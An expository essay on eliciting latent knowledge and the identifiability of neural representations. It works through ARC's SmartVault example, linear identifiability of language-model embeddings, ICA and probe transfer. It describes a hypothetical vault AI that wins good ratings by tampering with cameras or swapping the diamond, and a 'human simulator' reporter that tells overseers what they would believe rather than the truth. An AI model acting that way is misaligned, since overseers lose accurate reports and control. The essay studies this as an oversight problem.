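# Non-identifiable representations and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

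## What is being matched when a model's concepts are mapped onto ours?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows, including things its overseers cannot check for themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), posed the problem through a story about a diamond kept in a vault. A neural network computes with thousands of numbers, called activations, that have no human labels, and two networks can make exactly the same predictions while arranging those numbers differently. Before anyone can ask a network whether the diamond is in the vault, somebody has to decide which function of its activations counts as the diamond being there. How far the facts determine that choice is a question of identifiability, which statisticians have long studied.

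### The SmartVault and its two reporters

The SmartVault is an imaginary building, run by an AI, that guards a diamond with sensors and actuators. The AI's core is a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted videos get the highest ratings from that model. Many action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. Some rate well because they keep the diamond safe, and others because they swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, which looks the same on video.

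The predictor still had to forecast the video correctly, and Christiano and colleagues argue that it could hardly do so without representing the tampering somewhere in its internal state. They therefore add a *reporter*, a component that reads this state and answers questions in plain language. The obvious way to train it is to have people label easy scenes, in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is easy to spot, and hope that a reporter that matches these labels will also answer honestly about hard scenes.

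At least two very different reporters match the labels. The authors describe them by supposing that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depends on which.

- The *direct translator* computes the human's variables from the predictor's. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point (x, y, z). The translator runs through the points, finds the diamond, and checks whether its position lies inside the vault.
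- The *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions, works out what a person watching would conclude, and outputs that.

On the easy scenes the person is right, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same training loss. They give different answers about a theft that no viewer could detect. If the labels contain human mistakes, training favours the simulator because it reproduces them.

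Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about this tie in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A training strategy that does not favour any one of the systems that perform optimally in training may produce the simulator, even if every evaluation in training was correct, provided that the evaluator would go wrong somewhere outside the training conditions. (Christiano and colleagues try to break the tie by penalising reporters for properties such as size and running time.) Friedl and colleagues deliberately set aside differences in concepts, and their proof assumes that the human and the AI share one set of variables. So the tie would exist even if the AI's concepts matched ours exactly. If they do not match, a further difficulty is that nobody can say precisely what the honest reporter ought to compute.

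### Ontology identification

In this literature, an ontology is the set of objects and variables a model uses to describe the world. Christiano and colleagues use *ontology identification* for a special case of ELK in which the predictor does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human's, and the main challenge is to find the correspondence. It is unclear how much of ELK this case covers. When ARC announced the report, it described the mapping between the two models as ELK's core difficulty, but in the report Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

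*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses lower-level physics as its standard example of a mismatch: people think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids, while the AI thinks in terms of atoms. The report treats this as a useful picture rather than a likely one. It is also a fairly easy case, because it is clear what the translation should do, even though the translation may be long. An AI's concepts can also be higher-level than ours. For example, an AI might forecast society from principles about memes and sociology, with no variable for what a given person believes or wants. We could still derive predictions about that person, but we could not look up their beliefs or wants in the model.

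The authors worry most about a "messy" mismatch, in which the AI's variables are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and may not look like abstractions at all. The AI might mix rules of thumb about how to think with beliefs about objects, or it might work from a web of correlations that captures real regularities without any hierarchy.

For such a model, even the goal is hard to state. Christiano and colleagues concede in a footnote that they have no precise way to specify the translator's functions or to show why such functions should exist. Their intuition is that translation composes two correspondences, one from the predictor's variables to reality and one from reality to the human's variables. Friedl and colleagues leave open what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that maps to nothing in one's own model. Christiano and colleagues make the task easier by asking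 only for the "narrow" version, which covers plain questions with unambiguous answers. For example, if a thief has carried the diamond away, it does not matter that the concept "diamond" has a vague boundary.

### Identifiability and the ladder of equivalence

A *latent variable* is a quantity inside a model that nobody observes directly but that helps explain or predict the observations. In "latent knowledge", the word "latent" means something slightly different, because the facts are hidden from the person asking but the AI may well observe them. A *representation*, or encoding, is the set of internal values a network assigns to each input.

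A model is *identifiable* if the distribution of the data fixes its parameters. In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) state this formally as the condition that if two parameter settings θ₁ and θ₂ give the same distribution over observations, then θ₁ = θ₂. They use a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a hidden number z from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads whenever z is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 5 both give heads about 84% of the time, so no number of tosses can distinguish them.

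Requiring equal distributions to imply equal parameters is usually too strict, because some differences between parameters are harmless. The working definition therefore requires only that the parameters be *equivalent*, for some stated notion of equivalence. As *ICE-BeeM* (2020) points out, such a result is informative only if the equivalence class is narrow.

Suppose a network tracks the diamond with two numbers, its distance x from the door and its height h above the floor, both in metres. Another network could hold a different pair, p and q:

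| Allowed change | The new pair | How to get the height back |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling | p = 100h, q = x | h = p / 100 |
| Any invertible linear map | p = x + h, q = x + 2h | h = q − p |
| Any invertible map | p = x, q = h + x³ | h = q − p³ |

All of these pairs can produce the same outputs, because the later layers can undo the change. If one network passes its internal values z to a decoder g, another can pass T(z) to a decoder that applies the inverse of T and then g.

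If a representation is recovered up to reordering and rescaling, each number still stands for one thing, and a reader only needs to learn which thing and in what units. Independent component analysis (ICA), a method for separating mixed signals, recovers the sources to this degree when they are independent and non-Gaussian and the mixing is linear. If the representation is recovered only up to a general linear map, there may be no single number for a quantity such as height, but a weighted sum of the numbers recovers it. Classical factor analysis with Gaussian factors can't determine the factors beyond a rotation, because rotating them and adjusting the mixing matrix to compensate leaves the distribution of the data unchanged.

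An invertible map preserves all the information in a representation but may change how it is arranged. Encryption is one such map. A network that held an encrypted copy of the diamond's position would contain the position in a mathematical sense, but a reader without the key would learn nothing from it.

### Which encoding, and which reading

Two ambiguities hide in the phrase "the model's concepts", and people often run them together.

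One is an ambiguity of *encoding*. Many internal arrangements would have produced the same behaviour, and training settled on one of them. We may not be able to tell which from behaviour alone, but we can with access to the weights, because we can then compute the network's activations on any input.

The other ambiguity is one of *reading*, and it remains even with full access to the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to enumerate candidate explanations exhaustively. They found many subnetworks that computed XOR without error, and for each of these, several valid ways of interpreting its neurons as logic gates. They also tested two rival algorithms as explanations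 of the whole network. For each, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the matching change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each at several locations, so the tests did not pick out one explanation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that under reasonable assumptions any network maps onto any algorithm if there is no limit on the complexity of the alignment map, the function that matches activations to an algorithm's variables.

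Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic stance on which an explanation needs only to predict behaviour or help to control it, so having several that do this equally well may not be a problem. That stance is harder to accept for ELK, because the direct translator and the human simulator are two readings of the same fixed predictor that agree on every case a person can check. This ambiguity of reading would remain even if every training run produced a predictor with identical weights. The ambiguity of encoding matters in other situations, such as when someone works out a translation for one model and wants to use it on the next.

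### What happens when training is repeated

Retrain a network from a new random start and compare the encodings. Three cases are worth keeping apart.

Retraining a network on the same task can change the representation it learns. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on group operations, a family of tasks that includes clock arithmetic. The networks consistently learned one general algorithm, but the version they used varied with the random seed. In clock arithmetic, the algorithm places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. It usually does this on several circles, each with its own frequency (how many times one goes round the circle while counting through all the numbers). *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) reports the same variation in six retrained networks that add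 modulo 113, whose five strongest frequencies differ from seed to seed. Since 113 is prime, any frequency that is not a multiple of it gives each number its own place on the circle, so the task gives no reason to prefer one of these frequencies over another. In terms of the ladder, a circle at one frequency is an invertible function of a circle at another, but not a linear one.

Agreement between runs can be **repeatable but arbitrary** when it comes from something shared in how they were trained, and another encoding would have worked as well. *The Order Is The Message* (2026), which studies the effect of the order in which a network sees its training examples, contains a possible example. The strongest frequency was 101 on every seed tested, although each seed drew a different random subset of 300,000 training pairs. If the ordering selected that frequency, the agreement comes from the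 training schedule. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) describes a similar effect. Variational autoencoders, networks that compress data and reconstruct it, tend to align their internal axes with the main directions of variation in the data, though nothing in their design explicitly encourages this. The cause is a simplifying approximation in the encoder combined with the noise used in training. "Arbitrary" may be a little strong here, since the axes do reflect the structure of the data.

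Different training runs can converge on a *natural latent* because any good model has to contain it. A natural latent is a variable that makes parts of the world independent of each other once its value is known, and that can be worked out from each part alone. For example, suppose a biased coin is tossed ten thousand times and the results are split in two. Once the bias is known, neither half gives any further information about the other, and either half is enough to estimate the bias closely. Representing the bias in some form therefore helps a model predict one half from the other.

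The last two cases look the same from the outside. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) shows that agreement can easily mislead. Untrained vision networks also share structure with one another, presumably because they process the same images, but that structure differs strongly from what trained networks share. Among trained networks, how widely a dimension was shared correlated at 0.74 with how well it predicted responses in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. The correlation was 0.06 among untrained networks.

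### Consistent is not the same as correct

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) formalize this distinction in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. Let f and f′ be the encodings learned by two training runs, and let H be a class of permitted changes, such as a rung of the ladder. *Statistical identifiability* holds if, for any two runs that reach the minimum of the loss, some h in H brings h(f′) within a small tolerance of f. *Structural identifiability* holds if, for each run, some h in H brings h(f) close to u, the true factors that generated the data. The clock-arithmetic networks, with their varying frequencies, lack even statistical identifiability if H contains only linear maps.

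Linear regression shows that a result can be repeatable without matching the true relationship. If the true relationship is y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we fit a straight line, then with enough data every run returns the same line, y = x − 1/6. Nelson and colleagues note that such misspecified models still recover something definite about the world, which is the linear function nearest to the truth.

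Structural identifiability still does not guarantee that the recovered factors match human concepts. It recovers the factors that generated the data, assuming there is a well-defined set of them. "The diamond is in the room" might be one of these factors, or it might be a complicated function of many of them. In the second case, a model could recover every true factor and we would still have to translate them into human terms.

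## How far does a model's behaviour fix its internal variables?

A model's behaviour fixes its internal variables least in a *generative model*, which learns the distribution of its data by modelling each observation as the result of hidden factors. This is because training supplies only the observations, not the factors. Behaviour fixes the internal variables of language models more tightly because their last step has a known and simple form.

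### Two factors and a rotation

Suppose two factors generate every image from the vault's camera: the diamond's position z₁ and the brightness of the lamp z₂. We measure each from its average, in standard deviations, and assume that they are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A decoder g turns each pair into an image. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

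a = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and b = (z₂ − z₁) / √2

The rotation moves the point (1, 1) to about (1.41, 0). It doesn't change the point's distance from the origin (1² + 1² = 2 and 1.41² + 0² ≈ 2). The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on that distance, so the rotated variables a and b are also independent standard normal variables. A second model that drew a and b, rotated them back and applied g would produce the same images with the same frequencies.

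No single variable in the second model holds the diamond's position. Raising the variable a by one unit would shift the diamond by 0.71 and brighten the lamp by 0.71. More footage would not help us choose between the models, because they make the same predictions about all possible footage.

Rotation leaves the distribution unchanged only because the factors are Gaussian. If each factor were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the pairs would fill a square, and rotating the square by 45 degrees would change the distribution. This is why ICA, which assumes linear mixing, needs non-Gaussian factors. If the mixing can be nonlinear, making the factors non-Gaussian is no longer enough to identify them.

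### Why independence does not pin down the factors

Hyvärinen and Pajunen's proof in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999) constructs independent variables from practically any continuous data. For example, people's heights and weights are correlated. The first new variable is a person's height percentile in the whole population, and the second is that person's weight percentile among people of the same height. The second variable is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every height, so it is independent of the first. Together they still determine both measurements. With more measurements, each additional one becomes a percentile among cases that match on all the earlier ones.

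If we had started with weight instead, we would have got a different independent pair. We have no reason to think either pair represents the causes of body size, such as genes and diet. So a search for independent factors behind the data always succeeds, but it has infinitely many possible results.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version for *disentanglement*, the attempt to learn a representation in which each variable tracks one factor. For any two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many invertible maps leave the joint distribution of the factors unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one almost everywhere. The proof brings back the rotation. Here it is for two evenly spread factors with the values (0.84, 0.84):

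1. Replace each value by the point on the bell curve with the same percentile, which gives (1, 1).
2. Rotate by 45 degrees, which gives (1.41, 0).
3. Convert back to percentiles, which gives (0.92, 0.50).

The two new variables are again independent and evenly spread, and almost any other angle would also have worked. A flexible decoder can compensate for all three steps, so the data look the same. A representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to the first pair is thoroughly entangled with respect to the second, and it is impossible to tell from unlabelled data which pair a method should recover.

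Training might still tend to produce the right answer in practice. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six prominent methods of the time on seven image datasets with known factors. The random seed and the training settings affected the disentanglement scores more than the choice of method did, and they found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. The experiments are now dated because the methods were all variational autoencoders and most of the images were simple synthetic scenes. The theorem still holds, so any later success has to come from an assumption that it leaves out.

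One such assumption restricts the mixing. Hyvärinen and Pajunen found that with two factors the solution becomes unique up to a rotation if the mixing function preserves angles. (Another remedy is an auxiliary variable, such as a label or a time index.)

### What a language model's outputs determine

A language model predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one. Its last step has this form:

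p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), with the sum running over all tokens y′

Here f(x) is the *embedding*, the final-layer vector for the text x, and g(y) is the *unembedding*, a fixed vector for each token y. All the complicated computation happens inside f. Many image classifiers end the same way.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved the central theorem for such models in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2021). If two models give the same probabilities and satisfy a *diversity* condition, then an invertible matrix A connects their embeddings: f(x) = A f′(x) for every x. The argument is short. Choose a reference token y₀ and compare every other token with it:

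log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

The sum cancels in each log ratio, leaving a linear measurement of the embedding f(x). If the embedding has m dimensions, m independent measurements determine it. Two models with equal outputs have equal log ratios, so both embeddings are linear functions of the same numbers.

Suppose m is 2, and the difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) for two tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one model and (1, 1) and (0, 1) in another. A text with log ratios 2 and 1 has the embedding (2, 1) in the first model and (1, 1) in the second. A text with log ratios 0 and 3 has the embedding (0, 3) in the first model and (−3, 3) in the second. For both texts, the coordinates of the second model's embedding add up to the first coordinate of the first model's embedding, and the second coordinate is the same in both models.

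The theorem has three conditions:

- **Equal outputs.** The two models must agree on every input that can occur and on every token, including tokens with a probability of one in a billion.
- **The same form.** Both models must end in the dot product above, with the same vocabulary and the same final-layer width. Below that they can differ in depth and architecture.
- **Diversity.** The embeddings must span the whole m-dimensional space, and so must the difference vectors. The difference vectors supply enough measurements, and the embeddings make sure that A is invertible.

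Diversity requires more tokens than dimensions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models easily meet this requirement. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and a width on the order of a thousand. An ordinary image classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional final layer does not meet it. Its outputs give nine independent log ratios, which leaves 503 dimensions undetermined, and the outputs of a yes-or-no classifier fix only one dimension.

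The theorem establishes equivalence up to an invertible linear map, the middle rung of the ladder of equivalence. That is enough for a linear probe to transfer. If a probe with weights w reads a concept from f′, then a probe with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw reads the same values from f.

Two training runs would produce equal outputs if both reached the optimum and the optimum were unique. Nelson and colleagues show that the model family need not contain the true distribution of text, as long as each text has a single best approximation within the family and the network can express it. This requires every token to have a positive chance of coming next. If a token never follows a given text, no finite embedding is optimal, because lowering that token's probability further always improves the loss slightly.

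### Different widths, and properties that all or none share

Models from different laboratories rarely have the same width, and the diversity requirement may fail. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) drops both requirements. It starts from the fact that only part of an embedding affects the outputs. If the difference vectors all lie in a plane, for instance, the component of f(x) perpendicular to that plane contributes nothing to any of the dot products. The paper calls the number of dimensions that affect the outputs the model's *effective complexity*.

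They prove that two models give the same next-token distribution if and only if they have the same effective complexity and, once we project away the parts that have no effect, compatible invertible linear maps take one model's embeddings and unembeddings to the other's. So a model of width 3 can match one of width 2. The wider model's third coordinate could then hold anything, including a perfect record of where the diamond is, without changing any next-token probability.

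Marconato and colleagues use this to study regularities that researchers keep finding in language models. One of them concerns questions. Let s be a text such as "All roads lead to Rome" and let q be a query such as "Is the text written in English?". The embedding of s followed by q determines the model's answer. The model represents the query linearly if an affine map, a matrix followed by a shift, takes the embedding of s alone to the embedding of s with q attached, at least in the dimensions that matter for the answer:

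f(s, q) = B f(s) + c

The model's answer to q is then readable from f(s) with a linear probe, before anyone has asked the question.

Under conditions that keep the property inside the part of the representation that affects the outputs, either all models with a given next-token distribution have it or none do. When the widths match and diversity holds, the reason takes one line. Substitute f = A f′ and multiply by A⁻¹:

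f′(s, q) = (A⁻¹BA) f′(s) + A⁻¹c

The second model has the same property with a different matrix. However, such a probe recovers the answer the model would give. For example, if a model trained on human text would answer "yes" to "Is the diamond in the vault?" because a person watching would say so, the probe recovers "yes".

Equal outputs guarantee less about parallel directions. In many models, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is roughly parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues prove that models with equal outputs are guaranteed to share this property only within the subspace that affects the outputs. Outside it, an equivalent model could distort the steps by any amount, so they need not be parallel. Yet researchers routinely see the parallels in plots of the full space, where large distortions would have hidden them. They infer that something beyond the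 output distribution shapes what models learn. The diversity condition may happen to hold at the widths people use, or the architecture and training algorithm may favour certain members of the equivalence class. In the second case, the agreement between models would be repeatable but at least partly arbitrary. Marconato and colleagues also leave open why linear properties arise in the first place, since their theorem allows for none of the equivalent models having such a property as well as for all of them having it.

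### When the outputs are only nearly equal

Real models never have exactly equal outputs, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal outputs do not guarantee nearly equivalent representations if we measure closeness in the usual way.

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log of the ratio between two models' probabilities, weighting each outcome by its probability under the first model, so rare outcomes contribute little. Suppose two classifiers give a photograph the same probability of showing a cat, about 0.9999. The first gives "dog" a probability of one in ten thousand and "truck" one in a hundred million, and the second swaps these two. The KL divergence is only about 0.0009. But log ratios determine the embedding, and the log ratio of "dog" to "truck" is +9.2 in the first model and −9.2 in the second.

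Nielsen and colleagues turn this into a general construction, which is easiest to picture in two dimensions:

1. Place the unembeddings of the labels at equal spacing around a circle, all with length ρ.
2. Give each input an embedding that points closer to its own label than to any other.
3. Build a second model by shuffling the labels around the circle, and move each label's inputs along with it.
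4. Increase ρ while holding the embeddings fixed.

As ρ grows, both models become nearly certain of the same label for every input, and the KL divergence between them goes to zero. The embeddings do not change, and for a suitable shuffle no linear map turns one model's embeddings into the other's. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for embeddings that are linear transformations of each other, stayed at or below 0.001 throughout.

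As a corollary, two models trained on a dataset with one correct label per input can both reach a loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have representations that are far from linearly equivalent. Good performance is therefore not enough for the exact theorem to apply.

Something similar happens in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed. Each classifier was a ResNet-18, a standard network, with its final representation reduced to two dimensions. "Automobile" and "truck" were neighbours in all ten runs, as were "cat" and "dog", but other arrangements varied. "Airplane" was next to "bird" in five runs, and the other neighbour of "truck" was "ship" in one run and "horse" in another. These last two runs had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation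 between their representations was only 0.55.

This is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for the theorem, because the KL divergence between those two runs was about 1.1, which is not small, so their outputs did differ. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes, and they force the network to choose which classes to place near each other, a choice a wider network might not need to make. The pattern of what varied is still informative. The paper suggests that similar-looking classes stay together because separating them would hurt performance, while the other classes can be placed in several equally good ways.

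In a second experiment, Nielsen and colleagues trained networks of different widths to classify points in a plane, where each class was a slice of a circle together with the opposite slice. The networks had three layers of 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 units. They trained twenty seeds per setting and kept the networks with over 90% accuracy, which with six classes left 16 at the smallest width and all 20 at the largest. As width increased, both the average distance between the networks' output distributions and its spread across seeds fell, and the representations became more similar. The trend also appeared with 4, 10 and 18 classes. These networks are tiny and the task is artificial, so extending the trend to large models is only a reasonable guess.

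That experiment used a new distance, which compares how log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels, so unlikely labels count too. When this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between two m-dimensional representations is at most 2mε, on a scale where 1 means no similarity. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2m). This threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions, far below the distance of about 1.55 between the two CIFAR-10 networks, and 0.0005 for a thousand dimensions.

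A follow-up gives a simpler condition. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use the root-mean-square difference between two models' logits, the raw scores that the last step turns into probabilities. They prove that a small logit distance does guarantee embeddings that are close to linearly related. They also show when a small KL divergence would be enough. If no probability in either model falls below a floor τ, then

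(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front is at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.0001 would then allow a logit distance of 48.

Developers often train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" by minimizing the KL divergence between their predictions. Nielsen and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that students trained this way can match the teacher's predictions while losing concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher. On a set of images with labelled attributes, a student that matched the teacher's logits kept the attributes linearly separable, but one trained on KL divergence did not. So even if a linear probe works on a teacher, a retrained one may not work on a student whose predictions match the teacher's.

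### Earlier layers

The discussion so far concerns a network's last layer, but interpretability researchers mostly study the middle layers. Nelson and colleagues prove a theorem for the middle layers by making a strong assumption about the layers that follow.

A network can be split at the layer of interest into an encoder f, which computes the representation, and the remaining layers g. If two training runs produce f and g, and f′ and g′, with the same overall outputs, and g′ is invertible on its outputs, then applying g and then the inverse of g′ translates the first run's representation into the second's. Without further constraints, this translation could distort the representation as much as the warp-and-rotate maps in Locatello's proof. Nelson and colleagues rule out such maps by assuming that g and g′ almost preserve distances, stretching or shrinking the gap between nearby points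 by at most a factor of 1 + L. They also assume that g is smooth and never sends two representations to the same output, and that the set of representations is convex, so it has no holes or dents.

The translation then almost preserves distances as well. A map of ordinary space that preserves distances exactly can only be a combination of rotations, reflections and shifts, and an older result in geometry shows that a map which nearly preserves them lies near one that does. The two representations therefore agree, after such a rigid motion, to within

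ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ

where Δ is the diameter of the set of representations and c depends only on the number of dimensions.

The constant makes this guarantee much weaker than it looks. It is about 2.5 in one dimension and 18.8 in three. For the guaranteed error in three dimensions to be smaller than the whole cloud of representations, L must be below about 0.0014, which means the later layers can change distances by no more than 0.14%. We shouldn't expect that of a trained transformer. The authors concede that their condition is hard to test, but suggest that common training techniques push networks towards meeting it.

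The proof is also harder to apply to language models, because it requires outputs that agree exactly, and their final layers agree only up to a linear map, which can itself stretch distances. The argument seems to require treating the logits as the outputs and imposing the distance condition on the whole path from the chosen layer to the logits.

The theorem does better as a qualitative prediction. Nelson and colleagues trained 60 pairs of autoencoders on images of handwritten digits, varying how strongly the decoder could distort distances. They dropped 11 pairs that had trained badly. Among the rest, the less the decoder distorted distances, the better the two encodings in a pair matched after a rigid motion, even though the least distorting decoders reconstructed the digits worst.

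They also compared larger networks trained separately. The table shows how much two networks' representations still differ on average after different kinds of alignment, as a fraction of the largest distance between any two representations. A masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden parts of an image.

| Pair of networks | Layer | Reordering only | Rigid motion | Any linear map | ICA, then reordering |
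|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language) | final | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | middle | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | middle | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 (image classes) | final | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment of the Pythia models excellent. It is closer than a reordering achieves, but a mismatch of 0.131 is well above the zero that equal outputs would give, and dividing by the largest distance makes every figure look small. Last-layer theorems do not cover the middle layers of the masked autoencoders, yet the autoencoders were much closer to linearly related than the language models were. Nelson and colleagues did not test the middle layers of any language model.

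### What independent component analysis adds

If a representation is fixed only up to a linear map or a rotation, its individual variables are still undefined. ICA can remove most of that freedom if the representation has suitable statistics. Whitening first rescales the representation so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which reduces an unknown linear map to an unknown rotation. ICA then looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent, or as non-Gaussian, as possible. If both networks' representations have the same clear optimum, the results match up to the order and sign of the coordinates. Nelson and colleagues prove that this process increases a small initial mismatch by at most a bounded factor, as long as the optimum is well defined. It is not well defined for Gaussian coordinates because, as in the opening example, every rotation gives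 the same distribution.

In the table, ICA closed 25% of the gap between reordering and rigid motion for the Pythia models, 59% and 38% for the masked autoencoders, and 40% for ResNet-18. The Pythia figure gives rather little support for calling a coordinate of a language model "the same variable" in two training runs.

Recovering the true factors requires further assumptions. Nelson and colleagues prove that an autoencoder followed by ICA nearly recovers them if they are independent and non-Gaussian, the process that turns them into data almost preserves distances, and the reconstruction is perfect. This does not contradict Locatello's theorem, because the distance condition excludes the warped alternatives. On four image datasets with known factors, adding ICA to a plain autoencoder raised the average modularity score, which measures whether each variable encodes only one factor, from 0.39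 to 0.65. The best specialized method averaged 0.59. Almost all of the gain came from computer-generated scenes. On photographs of a real robot arm, the score rose only from 0.42 to 0.44, while a specialized method reached 0.51. The researchers also used the true factors to choose the training settings, so the scores show the method's best performance, not how well it would do without labels.

Some evidence also comes from data whose underlying factors are unknown. Nelson and colleagues used the representation in a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells to predict whether a gene had been disrupted, testing on held-out laboratory plates. ICA coordinates gave better predictions than randomly rotated ones for all six genes. For one gene, the scores were 0.749 and 0.725, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rotation ICA finds is evidently not arbitrary, though a coordinate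 may be useful without being a biological factor.

### Which layers and models the theorems cover

The exact theorem covers the final layer of models that end in the dot product and share a vocabulary. Marconato and colleagues expect a version for different vocabularies to hold on the tokens that both contain, but they have not proved it. If the outputs are close but not equal, the guarantee still holds when the logits are close. Only the near-distance-preserving result covers earlier layers, and nobody has shown that a large language model meets its conditions. There is no guarantee for a generative model with an unrestricted decoder. Separately trained large models may still be similar when measured, for reasons these theorems do not cover.

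A reporter has least to add in the covered cases. Under diversity, the log ratios of the outputs determine the final-layer vector up to a linear map, so the vector contains no information beyond what is in the outputs. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor ends in the same kind of layer and makes identical predictions for a scene with the real diamond and a scene with a perfect fake. Its final-layer vectors for the two scenes are then identical, and a reporter that reads only this layer cannot give different answers.

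If the predictor does distinguish the scenes, it does so in an earlier layer, and the later layers merge the two states into one prediction. The theorem for earlier layers assumes that this never happens, so it does not apply when the network represents something that its behaviour does not show. Two predictors could agree on every video and still record the swap in ways that are not related by any linear map or other simple transformation.

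## Does translation need identifiable variables, or only consistent ones?

Strictly speaking, a translation needs neither. If a reader gets the right answers from one encoding, every invertible re-encoding of it has a reader that gets the same answers. But the encoding affects how hard that reader is to find, and which reader people end up with when several fit their labels. How much this matters depends on what the translation is for.

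### Why re-encoding cannot destroy a translation

Let z be a predictor's internal state, and let r be a reader that answers some question correctly from z. Suppose another predictor holds h(z) instead, where h is an invertible map. The reader r′ = r ∘ h⁻¹, which undoes h and then applies r, works on the second predictor:

r′(h(z)) = r(h⁻¹(h(z))) = r(z)

*Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) uses the same cancellation to show that an unrestricted generative model is trivially non-identifiable. This cancellation makes the variables ambiguous, but it also guarantees that a translation still exists.

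It guarantees only that the new reader exists, and composing r with h⁻¹ can make a simple reader complicated. If a network stores the diamond's height as a separate number, a reader for "higher than one metre" compares that number with 1. If the network stores p = x and q = height + x³, the reader has to compute q − p³ first. A linear probe can't do that, and a more flexible reader will usually need more labels to learn it. A reader fitted to the first network will also give wrong answers on the second unless someone works out h.

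### The diamond and the screen

Let D be 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it isn't. Let S be 1 if the screen shows a diamond. People label only scenes they can check, and in all of those D and S agree. The variable D xor S is 1 when the two differ, which means that the screen is wrong. Here are three predictors that hold the same information in different variables:

| What happens | (D, S) | (D xor S, S) | (D, D xor S) |
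|---|---|---|---|
| No diamond, none shown | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Diamond present and shown | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Diamond stolen but still shown | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Diamond present but not shown | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

Only the top two rows occur in the labelled data. In every encoding, exactly four yes-or-no rules fit the labels: D, S, "both D and S" and "at least one of them". The encodings differ in which of these rules is simplest.

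- With **(D, S)**, a reader can copy either variable. Both readings fit equally well and are equally simple.
- With **(D xor S, S)**, the variable D xor S is 0 in every labelled scene, so the simplest rule copies S. It answers "yes" after the theft, which is wrong. Reading D means taking the xor of the two variables, which no linear probe can do.
- With **(D, D xor S)**, the simplest rule copies D and answers "no" after the theft.

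Even the units can matter. Take the linear probe that separates the labelled scenes by the widest margin. On (D, S) it answers "yes" when D + S is above 1, so the theft falls exactly on the boundary. If the predictor stores (D, 10S) instead, the probe answers "yes" when D + 100S is above 50.5, which amounts to reading S. If it stores (10D, S), the probe in effect reads D. (Standardizing the variables before fitting the probe brings back the tie.)

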